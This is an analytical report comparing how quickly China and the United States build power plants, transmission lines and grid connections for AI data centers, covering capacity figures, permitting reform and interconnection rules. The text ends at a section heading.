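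Both increases in demand include data centers. BloombergNEF expects data centers to account for 38% of American demand growth between 2024 and 2030 and 6% of China's, as Energy Connects reported. If those shares applied in 2025, the rest of the economy accounted for about 53 GW of the growth in China and 9 GW in the United States. Subtracting those amounts from the average output of the new plants leaves about 60 GW a year for Chinese data centers and 4 GW for American ones.

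The Chinese remainder is twice the electricity that all the AI chips sold worldwide by the end of 2025 would need. It is an upper limit, because new solar panels often produce less than the average installed panel where the local grid is already full at midday. Most of it is also potential output from coal plants that were little used. Growth in wind, solar and biomass output covered 97.1% of the growth in China's electricity use, according to *我国新能源新增发电量占全社会新增用电量97.1%* (丁, 孙 and 杨, 2026).

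Four gigawatts a year is far too little for American data centers if AI's power needs keep doubling. Existing plants can supply them with more power outside peak hours, but meeting peak demand is harder. NERC expects summer peak load to rise by an average of about 22 GW a year over the next decade. Adding 16 GW of firm capacity a year, as developers did in 2025, would not keep up even if no old plants closed. China's peak load rose by 50 GW in 2026, about a third of the firm capacity it added in 2025.

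### The slowdown of 2026

China is adding much less capacity in 2026 than in 2025. It built 250 GW in the first nine months, compared with roughly 360 GW in the same period of 2025. In July, the China Electricity Council forecast about 400 GW for the full year, according to Sxcoal's *China 2026 H2 power demand to rise 5-6% YoY* (2026). By October, it had lowered its forecast to "over 350 GW", according to 每日经济新闻's *中电联：预计2026年全年新增发电装机有望超过3.5亿千瓦* (2026). A total of 350 GW would be about a third below 2025. Reaching it would require 100 GW in the last quarter, which is plausible because Chinese developers usually finish many projects in December.

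Nearly all of the drop is in solar. 新华网's *截至10月底全国累计发电装机容量达41.6亿千瓦* (2026) lists 1,330 GW of solar capacity and 710 GW of wind at the end of October. Subtracting earlier totals shows that China added about 128 GW of solar in ten months, half as much as a year earlier, and about 70 GW of wind, the same as a year earlier.

The main cause is a change in how solar and wind farms get paid. Grid companies used to buy their output at a fixed price, usually the local benchmark for coal power. Document 136, a rule issued in January 2025, requires the farms to sell their power on the market instead. Projects that opened before 1 June 2025 could keep roughly the old price, so developers rushed to finish before that date. The rush helped make 2025 a record year and left fewer projects for 2026.

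Newer projects bid in provincial auctions for a guaranteed price on part of their output. If the auction price is 0.30 yuan per kilowatt-hour and the average market price is 0.20, the grid company pays the 0.10 difference. If the market price is 0.35, the generator pays back 0.05.

The auctions cut solar prices the most because all panels generate at the same hours, which pushes down the midday price. In Shandong province, the first auction set a price of 0.225 yuan per kilowatt-hour for solar, 43% below the coal benchmark, and 0.319 yuan for wind, 19% below it, according to the credit-rating agency China Chengxin International's *中国电力生产行业展望* (2026). At the national average of 1,088 hours of full output a year, a kilowatt of panels would earn 245 yuan a year at the new price, down from 430 yuan at the coal benchmark. Prices in some other provinces barely fell.

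The slowdown matters less for data centers than it appears to. China added about 80 GW of plants other than wind and solar in nine months, close to the 2025 pace, and these plants provide most of the firm capacity. Electricity demand has also been weak, growing by only 1.6% in the third quarter, as 林 reported, partly because the summer was cooler. The council now expects growth of 4 to 4.5% for the year, down from 5 to 6%.

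### How much China will build by 2030

BloombergNEF expected China to add more than 3,400 GW over five years, or more than 680 GW a year, almost six times as much as the United States. China's government plans to add 1,500 GW from 2026 to 2030, or 300 GW a year, with two-thirds of it renewable, according to Yew and Wen (2026), in *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage*.

The forecast now looks much too high. To meet it, China's annual additions would have to average 25% more than its 2025 record, and 2026 will fall far short of that. If China adds 350 GW in 2026, it would have to add more than 760 GW in each of the next four years.

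China will probably build more than it plans, since it tends to treat renewable targets as minimums. It set a goal of 1,200 GW of wind and solar by 2030 and passed it in 2024. Its new goal of more than 2,800 GW by 2030 requires adding only about 190 GW a year, and China had already added 170 GW by September in a weak year. For total additions, 300 to 450 GW a year seems a reasonable guess.

If China added 300 GW a year, it would add about six times as much as the United States does now, excluding batteries in both countries. That is half the 2025 ratio, although most of the difference would be solar.

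### Why China builds faster

Chinese builders have been able to count on rising demand. The country's electricity use has roughly doubled since 2015, S&P Global noted, and 5% growth now adds about as much each year as Germany uses. A Chinese company that builds a plant too early can expect demand to catch up within a few years, while an American utility that did the same in 2010 might have waited more than a decade.

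China's power companies also differ from those in the United States. Eleven large groups, most of them owned by the central government, generated 55.7% of China's electricity in 2024, according to China Chengxin. They borrow easily, at falling interest rates, and can accept returns too low to attract private investors. The government can also tell them to build. After the power shortages of 2021, it called for companies to start 80 GW of coal plants in 2022 and another 80 GW in 2023. Coal and gas capacity rose by 91 GW in 2025, which fits a construction time of two to three years.

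Construction times vary much more by type of plant than by country:

- **Solar farms and batteries** usually take from a few months to a year and a half once the developer has permits and a grid connection.
- **Wind farms** on land take one to two years.
- **Large gas plants** take two to three years, plus any wait for a turbine.
- **Coal plants** take two to three years in China. American developers have almost stopped building them.
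- **Nuclear plants** take five to seven years in China and took more than ten in the most recent American case.

For the faster types, most of the difference between the countries comes from getting permits, grid connections and equipment before construction. For nuclear plants, Chinese builders are also clearly quicker at construction itself. Zhangzhou 2, a reactor in Fujian province, took a little over five years from the start of construction in 2020 to commercial operation on 1 January 2026. Vogtle 3 and 4, twin reactors in Georgia, each took a little over ten years.

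Much of China's speed in building reactors seems to come from repetition. Sanmen 1, the first reactor to use the AP1000 design that Vogtle also uses, took more than nine years to build even though it is in China. From 2022 to 2025 China approved ten or eleven reactors a year, many of them with near-identical designs, so crews and suppliers go straight from one to the next. At the start of 2026 it had 60 operating reactors totaling 62 GW, and another 54 totaling 64 GW were approved or under construction. The United States has started and finished two large reactors this century.

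### Why American output stood still

Epoch AI's researchers argued in December 2025 that US electricity generation stayed flat for so long because there was little demand for more, rather than because the country forgot how to build, as is usually claimed. Lighting and appliances became more efficient and heavy industry grew slowly, so utilities had little reason to add more capacity than they closed. On this view, China's generation grew because its economy needed the electricity, and American companies will build once customers are willing to pay.

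US developers added 53 GW in 2025, the most since 2002, when they added even more, nearly all of it gas. At the credit that the grid operator PJM gives gas plants, a year like 2002 would yield over 40 GW of firm capacity, more than twice the firm capacity added in 2025. Developers built the 2002 plants with private money, within a few years of deciding to.

It is less clear that they could repeat it quickly. Demand has been growing again for several years, and the response so far has been mostly solar and batteries. According to Voltgrid News, developers' plans for the twelve months to September 2027 would increase gas capacity by 1.7 GW after closures and reduce coal capacity by 3.6 GW, leaving the United States with slightly less fuel-burning capacity despite the AI boom. Batteries, with 24 GW planned, would have to cover most of the growth in the evening peak. Epoch AI may be right about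 why construction stopped, but two decades of low demand also left fewer trained crews and factories, which will take time to rebuild.

### American plans to 2030

At the start of 2026, US developers planned to add a record 86 GW of capacity during the year, including 43 GW of solar, 24 GW of batteries, 12 GW of wind and 6 GW of gas. They usually add less than they plan. As late as August 2025, they expected to add 64 GW that year, according to EIA's *U.S. developers report half of new electric generating capacity* (2025), but they added 53 GW, or 83% of that. If they complete the same share of their 2026 plans, they will add about 71 GW.

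Even that may be optimistic for solar. Developers opened 11.5 GW of solar farms in the first half of the year, slightly less than in the first half of 2025, according to Goodlede's *Utility-Scale Solar Led US Power Plant Additions in First Half of 2026* (2026). To meet the plan, they would need to open 32 GW in the second half, about twice what they opened in the second half of 2025. Batteries are closer to schedule. Operators added 8.3 GW by June and plan another 14 GW by December, 26 GW in 2027 and 14 GW in 2028, according to the U.S. Energy Information Administration. The 2028 figure is probably lower because developers haven't yet reported all their projects for that year.

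Gas should make up a larger share of new US capacity towards 2030. In *An Inflection Point for the U.S. Power Sector* (2026), Taylor and Reolfi of the Environmental Defense Fund found that planned gas plants could now generate about as much electricity as planned wind and solar farms, after adjusting for capacity factors. Fossil fuels could reach a share of new capacity last seen in the early 2010s. The obstacles are a shortage of turbines and doubts about how many of the expected data centers will open.

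A federal tax law passed in July 2025 ended the main credits for wind and solar farms that start construction after 4 July 2026, unless they are running by the end of 2027. This gives developers a reason to finish projects early and could mean fewer are completed later in the decade, much as Document 136 did in China. An analyst quoted in e-mc2.gr's *Solar and Batteries Lead US Power Plant Additions by a Lot* expected a slowdown more than a reversal, because data centers still need whatever developers can build quickly and cheaply.

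Permits have also become harder to predict. The Trump administration has held up wind and solar projects, including offshore wind farms that were already under construction. Solar additions fell from 30.8 GW in 2024 to 27.2 GW in 2025, and PV Tech's *EIA* (2026) reported that much of the slowdown had been blamed on policy. But developers still rarely cancel projects outright. Taylor and Reolfi found that in 2025, developers cancelled 4.7% of planned clean capacity and 2.9% of planned fossil capacity.

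The administration's preference for gas would help most with firm capacity, but gas plants ordered now will mostly open near the end of the decade. Delays to solar and batteries reduce supply sooner. According to EconoTimes (2026), PJM's latest capacity auction, for the year starting in June 2028, fell 6.8 GW short of its requirement, a slightly larger shortfall than in the previous auction.

### What China pays for building ahead of demand

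Building power plants before they are needed means paying for them while they stand idle. In China, coal and gas plants' utilisation hours fell by 232 in 2025, and many plants could not survive on electricity sales alone. Since 2024 they have also received a fee for being available, usually 100 yuan a year per kilowatt. Coal plants collected about 95 billion yuan ($13 billion) in these fees in the first year, according to China Chengxin. From 2026 the fee has to cover at least half of a plant's fixed costs, up from 30% in most provinces, which could raise the total to around 150 billion yuan. Electricity customers, including data centers, pay these fees.

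Power companies' debts are growing too. Coal plants have benefited from cheaper fuel, but wind and solar companies face lower prices and more curtailment, where operators discard power the grid can't take. Some are still waiting for subsidies the government promised years ago. China Chengxin still considers the industry's finances stable, largely because state-owned companies can keep refinancing their debt. An American developer facing the same falling prices and idle plants would probably have to stop building.

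The effect on emissions is harder to judge. China's coal and gas plants generated 1% less electricity in 2025, their first annual decline in ten years, according to The Standard's *Renewables push China's fossil-fuelled power into first annual drop in 10 years* (2026). Yet China opened many more of these plants that year. A coal plant that rarely runs emits little, but it can last for decades, and its owner and province will want it to earn money. If China used idle coal plants to supply 30 GW of AI chips around the clock, the plants would emit roughly 220 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, about 2% of the country's current emissions.

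## Transmission: moving power to where data centers are

Much of China's new generating capacity is far from the companies that want electricity. Coal, wind and sunshine are most plentiful in the north and west, while most factories, large cities and technology firms are near the coast. Inner Mongolia, Yunnan, Shanxi, Xinjiang and Sichuan each exported over 100 TWh more electricity than it imported in 2025, according to China Electricity Council figures in GMT8 Press' *In 2025, China's investment in power grid construction projects increased by 5.1%* (2026). Flows between the country's regional grids totaled 998 TWh, nearly a tenth of the electricity China used.

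The United States has a milder form of the same problem. Its best wind is on the Great Plains and its best sun is in the Southwest, but its largest cluster of data centers is in Northern Virginia. When the lines between regions are full, grid operators have to run expensive plants near customers while cheaper ones farther away stand idle. This congestion and similar inefficiencies cost $11.5 billion in 2023, 45% more than the year before, Works in Progress found.

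Both countries can also move fuel instead of electricity. American developers can pipe natural gas to a plant beside the data center, and China ships coal by rail and sea to plants on its coast. Wind, sunlight and rivers can't be shipped, and they supply most of China's recent growth in generation. Comparing only the number of power lines therefore overstates America's disadvantage, at least while the United States can get enough gas turbines.

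### How an ultra-high-voltage line works

China moves much of this power on ultra-high-voltage (UHV) lines, which carry direct current at 800 kilovolts (kV) or more, or alternating current at 1,000 kV or more. The longest lines use direct current. At the sending end, transformers raise the voltage and a converter station turns the grid's alternating current into direct current. On an 800 kV line, the power travels along two sets of wires, one at +800 kV and the other at −800 kV, so the voltage between them is 1,600 kV. At the receiving end, a second converter station turns the direct current back into alternating current for the local grid.

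Alternating current reverses direction 100 times a second on China's grid, and each reversal discharges and recharges the line itself. This takes up more of the capacity of longer lines. Direct current avoids the problem and lets operators set exactly how much power flows. But converter stations are expensive, so direct current usually pays off only beyond about 600 km.

The loss is easy to estimate. An 8 GW line at ±800 kV carries 5,000 amperes (8 GW ÷ 1,600 kV), and each set of wires has a resistance of roughly 4 ohms per 1,000 km:

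> heat loss per set of wires = current² × resistance = 5,000² × 4 = 100 MW

Both sets of wires together lose 200 MW, or 2.5% of the power, for every 1,000 km. The converter stations together lose about another 1.5%, so a 2,000 km line loses about 6.5% in total at full load. At ±500 kV, the same wires would have to carry 8,000 amperes and lose 6.4% per 1,000 km.

### China's network and what it costs

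China had 25 ultra-high-voltage (UHV) direct-current lines in operation by September 2026, according to the National Energy Administration's briefing in 新华网's *从三个“新”看前三季度全国能源形势* (2026). Those lines probably have about 200 GW of capacity, since most UHV lines carry about 8 GW and the largest in operation carries 12 GW. The briefing's capacity figure of over 340 GW would average 13.6 GW per line, so it almost certainly includes other lines, presumably the alternating-current and lower-voltage ones that also carry power between provinces. The comparable total was 270 GW five years earlier, Xinhua reported in July 2026.

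A UHV line in China usually takes about two years from government approval to operation. The line from the Baihetan dam to Jiangsu province, over 2,000 km long, took about 20 months, and the one from Hami in Xinjiang to Chongqing took about two years. Planning adds time before approval, as provinces bargain over who will take the power and at what price.

Grid investment in 2025 was 639.5 billion yuan (about $90 billion), up 5.1%, and spending on direct-current projects rose by 25.7%. For the first nine months of 2026 there are two official totals:

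- **459.4 billion yuan**, from the China Electricity Council, covers investment completed in grid projects. It is the continuation of the 2025 series and was 4.9% higher than a year earlier, 林 reported.
- **Over 600 billion yuan**, from the National Energy Administration, covers all fixed-asset investment by grid companies. It presumably includes things such as buildings, computer systems and pumped-storage plants, although the agency didn't itemise it.

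Comparing the 600 billion with the council's total for the same months of 2025, about 438 billion, gives a false increase of 37%. In the council's series, investment grew by 6.8% in the third quarter. That growth rate was 22.1 percentage points higher than in the second quarter, when investment must have fallen by about 15%.

State Grid, the state-owned company that serves most of China, plans up to 4 trillion yuan of fixed-asset investment (also the broader measure) from 2026 to 2030, 40% more than in the previous five years, according to the IEA's *15th Five-Year Plan for Power Grid Development* (2026). The government wants grid companies to build "moderately ahead of schedule", according to Zhitong Finance's *Two departments* (2025). China already builds power plants this way.

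### The American record

The United States has no UHV lines. Its highest transmission voltage is 765 kV, which it first used in 1969. In American statistics, "high-voltage" usually means 345 kV and above, and construction of these lines has fallen sharply since the early 2010s.

| Period | New lines of 345 kV or more, average per year |
|---|---|
| Early 2010s | 1,700 miles |
| 2015–2019 | 925 miles |
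| 2020–2023 | 350 miles |
| 2024 | 888 miles |

The averages are from Grid Strategies, as reported in Tallman Equipment's *55 miles of high-voltage transmission lines added in 2023*. For 2024, Americans for a Clean Energy Grid (2025) first published 322 miles, which many articles still repeat, but the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) later revised its data, and the corrected figure is 888 miles. The country needs roughly 5,000 miles a year within its grid regions, according to an estimate in pv magazine's *Transmission build last year was at one fifth the pace needed* (2025), so even the corrected figure is less than a fifth of the need.

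China completed 47,529 km (about 29,500 miles) of lines rated 220 kV or higher in 2025. That is 33 times the American figure of 888 miles, but the ratio overstates China's lead because the American figure leaves out smaller lines that China's total includes. The Department of Energy's *National Transmission Needs Study* (2026) finds that the United States energized between 8,700 and 12,500 miles a year from 2016 to 2023, but using this count understates the lead because it includes upgrades, rebuilds and lines as small as 69 kV. China's total is more than twice the top of that range, so its true lead is somewhere between the two ratios.

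American utilities spent more than $25 billion on transmission in 2023, up from about $20 billion in 2013, so money isn't the main obstacle to building it. But over 90% of the 2023 spending went to lower-voltage projects. Much of the spending replaces old equipment, according to the National Academies. Such projects are easier because a utility can often do them within its own territory.

Transmission construction for the period peaked in 2013 at nearly 4,000 miles, much of it in Texas. In 2008, the state ordered a set of lines to bring wind power from its west to its cities, and utilities finished about 3,600 miles of them in under six years. A single regulator approved the lines and spread the cost over all customers on the grid.

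Several large projects are now under way or have approval:

- **TransWest Express**, a 732-mile line, will carry 3 GW from Wyoming to Nevada. Its developers applied for federal permits in the late 2000s, started building in 2023 and expect to open it in stages from about 2027.
- **Boardman to Hemingway**, a 500 kV line of about 300 miles between Oregon and Idaho, dates from 2007. Construction began in 2025.
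- **The Midwest's grid operator, MISO,** approved $21.8 billion of lines in December 2024, including a network of new 765 kV lines. It expects them to open from 2032 to 2034.
- **Texas** chose 765 kV in 2025 for new lines to the oil fields in its west, due around 2030.

### One American line and one Chinese line

The SunZia transmission line carries power from a large wind farm in New Mexico to Arizona and on to California. It took nearly two decades to get through permits and lawsuits (St. John, 2026, *Transmission lines are the big winner of new permitting reform bill*). The Chinese line from northern Shaanxi to Anhui began full operation on 30 June 2026.

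| Stage | SunZia | Northern Shaanxi to Anhui |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 3 GW, about 885 km | 8 GW, about 1,070 km |
| Planning | Private developers proposed it in 2006 | The government's plan for 2021–2025 included it |
| Who pays | The developer, from sales of wind power | State Grid, from fees the government sets |
| Main approvals | Federal in 2015 and 2023, Arizona in 2016, New Mexico in 2022 | Central government |
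| Construction | September 2023 to 2026 | March 2024 to June 2026 |

Construction took between two and three years in both countries. Nearly all of the difference came earlier.

**Planning.** In the United States, the developers of the SunZia transmission line had to find a route, generators and buyers themselves, and then ask each authority for permission. In China, the central government decides which province will send power and which will receive it, and State Grid builds the line.

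An interstate line benefits customers in several states, and those states have to agree on how to split the cost. States that the line only crosses have little reason to pay. The Congressional Research Service's *Electricity Transmission Permitting Reform* lists cost allocation as one of the main obstacles, along with weak planning across state borders. The SunZia line avoided the dispute because its owner, Pattern Energy, also built the wind farm it serves and could recover the cost of both by selling the power, but few lines share an owner with the plant that supplies them.

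**Permits.** Much of the route crosses federal land. The government approved it in 2015, after the developers had agreed to bury sections near a missile range. New Mexico's regulators then rejected the application in 2018, and the developers changed the route, which meant a second federal review that ended in 2023. In China, one central approval covers the whole line, and provincial governments help to carry it out. Anthropic's *Build AI in America* (2025) gives three to six months as the typical time for Chinese construction permits in general, and attributes the speed partly to laxer standards. (Anthropic develops AI models and was arguing for faster American permits.)

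**Landowners.** SunZia had fewer private owners to deal with because much of its route is on public land. Grain Belt Express, a line planned from Kansas eastward across farmland, had a much harder time. Missouri's regulators rejected it twice before approving it in 2019, and an Illinois court overturned Illinois's approval in 2024. Landholders in China have far less power to refuse, since the state or village collectives own the land. Grid companies in China pay compensation for tower sites and damaged crops.

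Native American tribes and conservation groups sued in January 2024 over the SunZia transmission line's route through Arizona's San Pedro Valley. A judge let construction continue and dismissed the case, but an appeals court revived it in 2025, when the line was almost complete. Chinese courts rarely stop a project the central government has approved.

SunZia is an extreme case, but an interstate high-voltage line takes ten years on average, if it gets built at all, according to *Estimating the US Energy System Impacts of BAAJA* (King, Bower and colleagues, 2026). The median federal environmental review took 34 months for power lines and 15 months for pipelines. Review therefore accounts for less than a third of the ten years, so a reform that only speeds up reviews would leave most of the delay in place.

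### What the 2026 permitting law changes

President Trump signed the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA) on 3 December 2026, and it covers more of the permitting process than earlier reforms did. Opponents now have 150 days to challenge an environmental review in court, instead of six years, and only people who commented during the review can sue, according to Joule Post's *BAAJA Permitting Reform Becomes Law and Cuts NEPA Lawsuits to 150 Days* (2026). A court that finds a flaw can send the review back for correction but can't cancel the approval. The groups that sued over SunZia filed about eight months after the second federal decision, so they would probably have missed the new deadline.

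Developers can also take a line to FERC if a state has neither approved nor denied it after a year, as St. John explains. Congress first gave FERC some power to bypass the states in 2005, but court decisions blocked early attempts to use it. The bill as introduced also ended existing utilities' federal right to build new lines in their territory before anyone else could bid, according to DiGangi (2026), in *Senate permitting bill would expand federal role in transmission siting*. It sets a federal framework for dividing the costs of lines and requires grid operators to plan lines between regions, which Lala (2026), in *The bipartisan permitting bill gets transmission right*, considers the biggest improvement in decades.

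King and colleagues modeled the first version of the bill and expected it to nearly triple the rate at which the country builds transmission lines between regions. But the current rate is very low. Developers finished only one such line in 2024, and it was 125 miles long. The estimate may also overstate the bill's effect, because FERC's Order 1920 of 2024 already required grid operators to plan their regional networks 20 years ahead. NRDC's *BAAJA Electric Sector Modeling* (2026) criticizes other models for attributing all the gains from regional planning to the bill. NRDC, an environmental group, opposed the bill as a whole but supported its transmission provisions.

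Neither reform has produced a line yet. Grid operators are still working out how to comply with Order 1920, and federal agencies have until June 2027 to rewrite their procedures for the new law. In *Trump signs landmark energy permitting bill into law*, Geman (2026) expects lobbying over transmission planning and how much data centers should pay for the grid. Even if the law cut a line's average time from proposal to opening from ten years to five, a line proposed now would open around the end of 2031.

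Putting new wires on existing towers would help sooner. Modern cables can carry up to about twice as much current as old ones of the same size, and utilities can often install them in two or three years. The law exempts such projects from federal environmental review. St. John cites a 2024 study by the University of California, Berkeley, and the think tank GridLab, which found that replacing wires widely could quadruple the pace at which the United States adds transmission capacity by 2035.

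### Where China's lines fall short

China discarded about 6% of its wind and solar output in the first half of 2025, compared with 3–4% a year earlier. This curtailment is worst in the west. Tibet has lost about a third of its solar output in recent years, and Qinghai, Gansu and Xinjiang have lost roughly a tenth. Solar farms can open well before the lines meant to carry their power. Curtailment was much worse in 2016, when the country discarded 17% of its wind power.

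At a rate of 6%, about 140 TWh of power would be discarded over a full year. Running all the AI chips sold worldwide by the end of 2025 for a year would take a little under twice that. A data center couldn't run on discarded power alone, though, because most of it comes around midday or on windy nights.

Western plants throw electricity away even though many of the lines leaving the west aren't full. The 998 TWh sent between regions in 2025 was 34% of what 340 GW of lines could carry in a year at full capacity. Actual average use was higher, because the 340 GW includes lines within the southern regional grid while the 998 TWh excludes the electricity they carried, but it was probably still below half.

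Part of the reason is the mix of plants at the sending end. A recent 8 GW line typically draws on about 4 GW of coal plants and more than 10 GW of wind and solar. On a still evening, it may carry little more than the coal plants' output, when coastal cities need power most. A line of this size can also fail all at once, so operators may limit its flow until the receiving grid can withstand the sudden loss of 8 GW. The line from Gansu to Hunan ran far below its design capacity for years, partly for this reason.

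Provincial politics also restricts the flow of power between provinces. A province that imports power loses tax revenue and jobs at its own plants, so officials often prefer local coal to cheaper electricity from elsewhere. Provinces also fix many exchanges in advance through long-term contracts, which are hard to change in an emergency. During the 2022 drought, Sichuan kept sending hydropower to the east under such contracts while its own factories shut down.

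The government has been trying to replace these arrangements with a national market. Companies traded 64% of the country's electricity on markets in 2025, up from less than 15% a decade earlier, according to GMT8 Press' *National Development and Reform Commission* (2026). But about three-quarters of that trade stays within a single province. Huanqiu's *利好!4万亿元,投资方向确定了!* reported that an official at the China Electricity Council expected transfers between provinces to cover nearly all local shortages at peak times in 2026. That forecast seems to have been right, though the summer was too mild to test it well.

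### East Data, West Computing

China is also moving data centers closer to the power. In 2022 it launched "East Data, West Computing", which steers new data centers to eight hubs. Four of them, in Inner Mongolia, Ningxia, Gansu and Guizhou, have cheap electricity and cool weather. The other four are close to large numbers of users, around Beijing, Shanghai, the Guangdong coast and the inland cities of Chengdu and Chongqing. An optical fiber costs far less than a UHV line, and a data center in Ningxia avoids the line losses and the wait for new lines.

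The delay for users on the coast, the usual objection to the programme, is less of a problem for AI than it was for much of the ordinary cloud computing of 2022. Light travels about 200 km per millisecond in fiber, so a signal takes at least 16 milliseconds to go from Shanghai to Ningxia and back, some 3,200 km in a straight line. Real routes are longer and pass through switches, which might bring the delay to 30 milliseconds. That is too slow for some financial trading and noticeable in some games, but a chatbot often takes several hundred milliseconds to begin its answer, and no user is waiting during training.

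Occupancy has been a bigger problem. The rules called for new sites to fill at least 65% of their racks, but press reports in 2025 described many sites using only 20 to 30% of their computing power. Local governments had financed data centers without customers, and some had bought chips poorly suited to training large models. AI use has grown quickly since, so those figures may be out of date. Still, they show that cheap western power didn't attract enough customers by itself. They are little evidence of whether the grid could supply the data centers at full use.

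China's National Energy Administration forecasts that computing will use 800 TWh in 2030, an average of 91 GW. That would be about 6% of the country's electricity, compared with the 2% BloombergNEF forecast. Chinese data centers used 166 TWh in 2024, according to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Power Surge*, so the official forecast implies that use will grow nearly fivefold in six years. Sending all of the additional electricity from the west to data centers on the coast would take about nine more UHV lines running at full capacity, or around 20 if China used them only as much as it seems to use its existing ones.

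Some sites in western China may rely less on the public grid. By September 2026, local authorities had approved 12 projects to supply computing centers directly from wind or solar farms over dedicated lines. American developers are also building closer to sources of power, but without a national program. OpenAI's 1.2 GW Stargate site is in Abilene, in the windy part of Texas, about 150 miles west of the nearest big city.

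## Connecting a data center: time to power in each country

A data center needs permission and equipment to draw electricity from the grid, even if it is beside a wind farm or a large power line. Getting both, called interconnection, often takes longer than building the data center. *From Grid to Chip* (Song, Kong and colleagues, 2026) puts construction at 18 to 36 months and grid work at 5 to 10 years. Time to power, the wait from a developer's request until the site can draw its full load, therefore depends mostly on the grid.

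### From request to full load

In the United States, the developer first sends a request to the utility that owns the local power lines, stating the site's location and peak power demand. Some grid operators charge for studying the request. The Southwest Power Pool (SPP), which runs the grid on the central plains, charges a $10,000 fee and requires a $100,000 deposit for its main study of a large user, according to FERC's *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (2026).

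Engineers then simulate the grid with the new load added. They check whether any line or transformer would overload, whether the voltage would stay within limits, and whether the grid would keep working after a fault. Suppose a substation can carry 900 MW and the utility has promised 700 MW to other customers. A 300 MW data center would exceed the remaining 200 MW, so it has to wait for an upgrade, even if the overload would last only a few hours a year.

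AI training makes the studies harder because thousands of servers start and stop calculating together. *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (Newkirk, Gerber et al., 2026) reports that one server's draw can jump by thousands of watts within milliseconds. A site with 100,000 GPUs has about 12,500 such servers, and if each dropped by 3 kilowatts at once, the load would fall by about 37.5 MW. SPP can require a separate study of these fast changes, with another $200,000 deposit. It also normally limits a large user to changes of 20 MW per minute, so a 1 GW site would need 50 minutes to go from zero to full load.

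The utility then builds the upgrades identified in the studies, from heavier wires nearby to a new regional line. The site also needs its own substation, with transformers that can take years to arrive. Finally, engineers test the connection and switch it on, usually in stages, so the first data halls may open a year or more before the site reaches full load.

Song and colleagues list these lead times, from planning to connection:

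| Region | Lead time | Data centers operating | Data centers planned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokyo | 10 years | 1.2 GW | 1.7 GW |
| Northern Virginia | 7 years | 11.3 GW | 37.5 GW |
| Atlanta | 5 years | 1.8 GW | 10 GW |
| Dallas | 2.5 years | 1.8 GW | 10 GW |
| Mumbai | 2 years | 0.75 GW | 1.0 GW |

The round numbers suggest that these are estimates, not averages of completed projects. *Large Load Reform*, by Majkut, Garcia and Gilchrist, also gives seven years as the longest American wait. But companies can train models almost anywhere with enough power, and a developer who can choose Dallas over Northern Virginia saves more than four years. So the wait in Virginia is a poor guide to how fast the whole country can add AI computing.

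### Power plants wait in a different queue

Power plants wait in one queue for permission to send electricity into the grid, and large users wait in another for permission to take it out. News stories about "the interconnection queue" often confuse the two. MISO, the Midwest's grid operator, had about 125 GW in its study cycles in November 2026, all of it generation and storage (Howland, 2026, *FERC approves MISO plan to speed legacy interconnection study process*).

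In the region run by the grid operator PJM, which includes Northern Virginia, data center developers normally apply to the local utility for a connection, while power plant developers apply to PJM. Each utility has its own procedure. PJM then checks the utility's planned local upgrades, mainly to make sure they won't harm the wider grid.

A delay in one queue can still hold up the other. Even if a data center has all the wires it needs, the region may lack firm capacity because new plants are waiting for their own studies. In June 2026 FERC approved a temporary fast track for large new plants in PJM, but it is limited to 10 requests a year.

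Studying a power plant and a data center separately can also lead to unnecessary construction. A study of a 1 GW plant assumes that 1 GW has to leave the area, and a study of a 1 GW data center assumes that 1 GW has to come in, but if the two are neighbors, little of that power travels far. Since January 2026, SPP has had a faster process for plants that serve only one large user and are at most two substations away from it.

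### Duplicate and speculative requests

A developer who wants one 500 MW data center may ask five utilities for 500 MW each and build wherever the connection comes first. If every utility counts the request, regional forecasts include 2.5 GW of demand, 2 GW of which will never exist. FERC commissioner Rosner (2026) wrote that current rules encourage developers to "shop around" in this way. Engineers waste time studying connections that won't be built, and the inflated forecasts can raise prices for everyone.

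It is hard to tell how much of the queue represents real projects. AES Ohio, a utility in PJM, expects 6.3 GW of new load by 2032, which would nearly triple its peak. Requests to another Ohio utility, AEP Ohio, fell from about 30 GW to 13 GW after regulators let it charge new data centers for at least 85% of the power they reserve, whether they use it or not, for up to 12 years. Some of the developers who left may have had real projects and gone elsewhere, but a drop of more than half suggests that the queue's total is not a reliable forecast.

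Regulators in more than half the country now have special terms for large users, according to Rosner. These "large-load tariffs" typically set minimum payments, deposits and fees for leaving early. A 2025 Texas law requires users of 75 MW or more to pay at least $100,000 for the first study, prove that they control the land and disclose duplicate requests in the state. Grid operators are also replacing "first come, first served" with "first ready, first served", which favors projects that have land and financing.

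*Efforts to curb data center speculation gain ground across the US* (Martucci, 2026) lists the way utilities make money as one obstacle to these reforms. Most American utilities earn a regulated return on what they build, so they have less reason than their customers to doubt a large demand forecast.

### Federal rules

In October 2025, Energy Secretary Chris Wright told FERC to consider standard rules for connecting large users. On 18 June 2026, FERC ordered six regional grid operators to justify their current rules within 60 days or propose better ones. The orders did not themselves change any operator's rules (Foley & Lardner, *FERC Issues Six Tailored “Show Cause” Orders to Accelerate Large Load Interconnection*). They cover five areas: faster studies, clearer costs, on-site power plants, new services for flexible loads, and joint studies of plants and nearby users. Majkut and colleagues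 assessed each operator's existing rules in each area and judged only 6 of the 30 combinations plausibly good enough.

The Southwest Power Pool (SPP) has gone furthest in letting data centers connect early. Under a service that FERC approved in June, a data center can connect before all the upgrades and power plants it needs are ready. For up to seven years, it can draw whatever power is available on the grid, but it must cut back when told to.

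PJM tried something similar and failed. It asked FERC to approve an interim service for new users of 50 MW or more from June 2027, POWER Magazine reported. PJM could have cut power to those that had not brought matching new generation. FERC rejected most of it on 9 October, finding that the plan intruded on the states' authority and appeared discriminatory, according to Howland (2026), in *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*. FERC oversees wholesale markets and interstate transmission, while states oversee sales to final customers, which data centers usually are.

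On 16 November, grid operators filed new proposals, including PJM's plan to study large users and power plants together in a single one-year review (Howland, 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*). That could remove much of the uncertainty at the start of a project. It would do little for a site that needs a new regional line, which would still take years to build after the review.

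### The promise to pay

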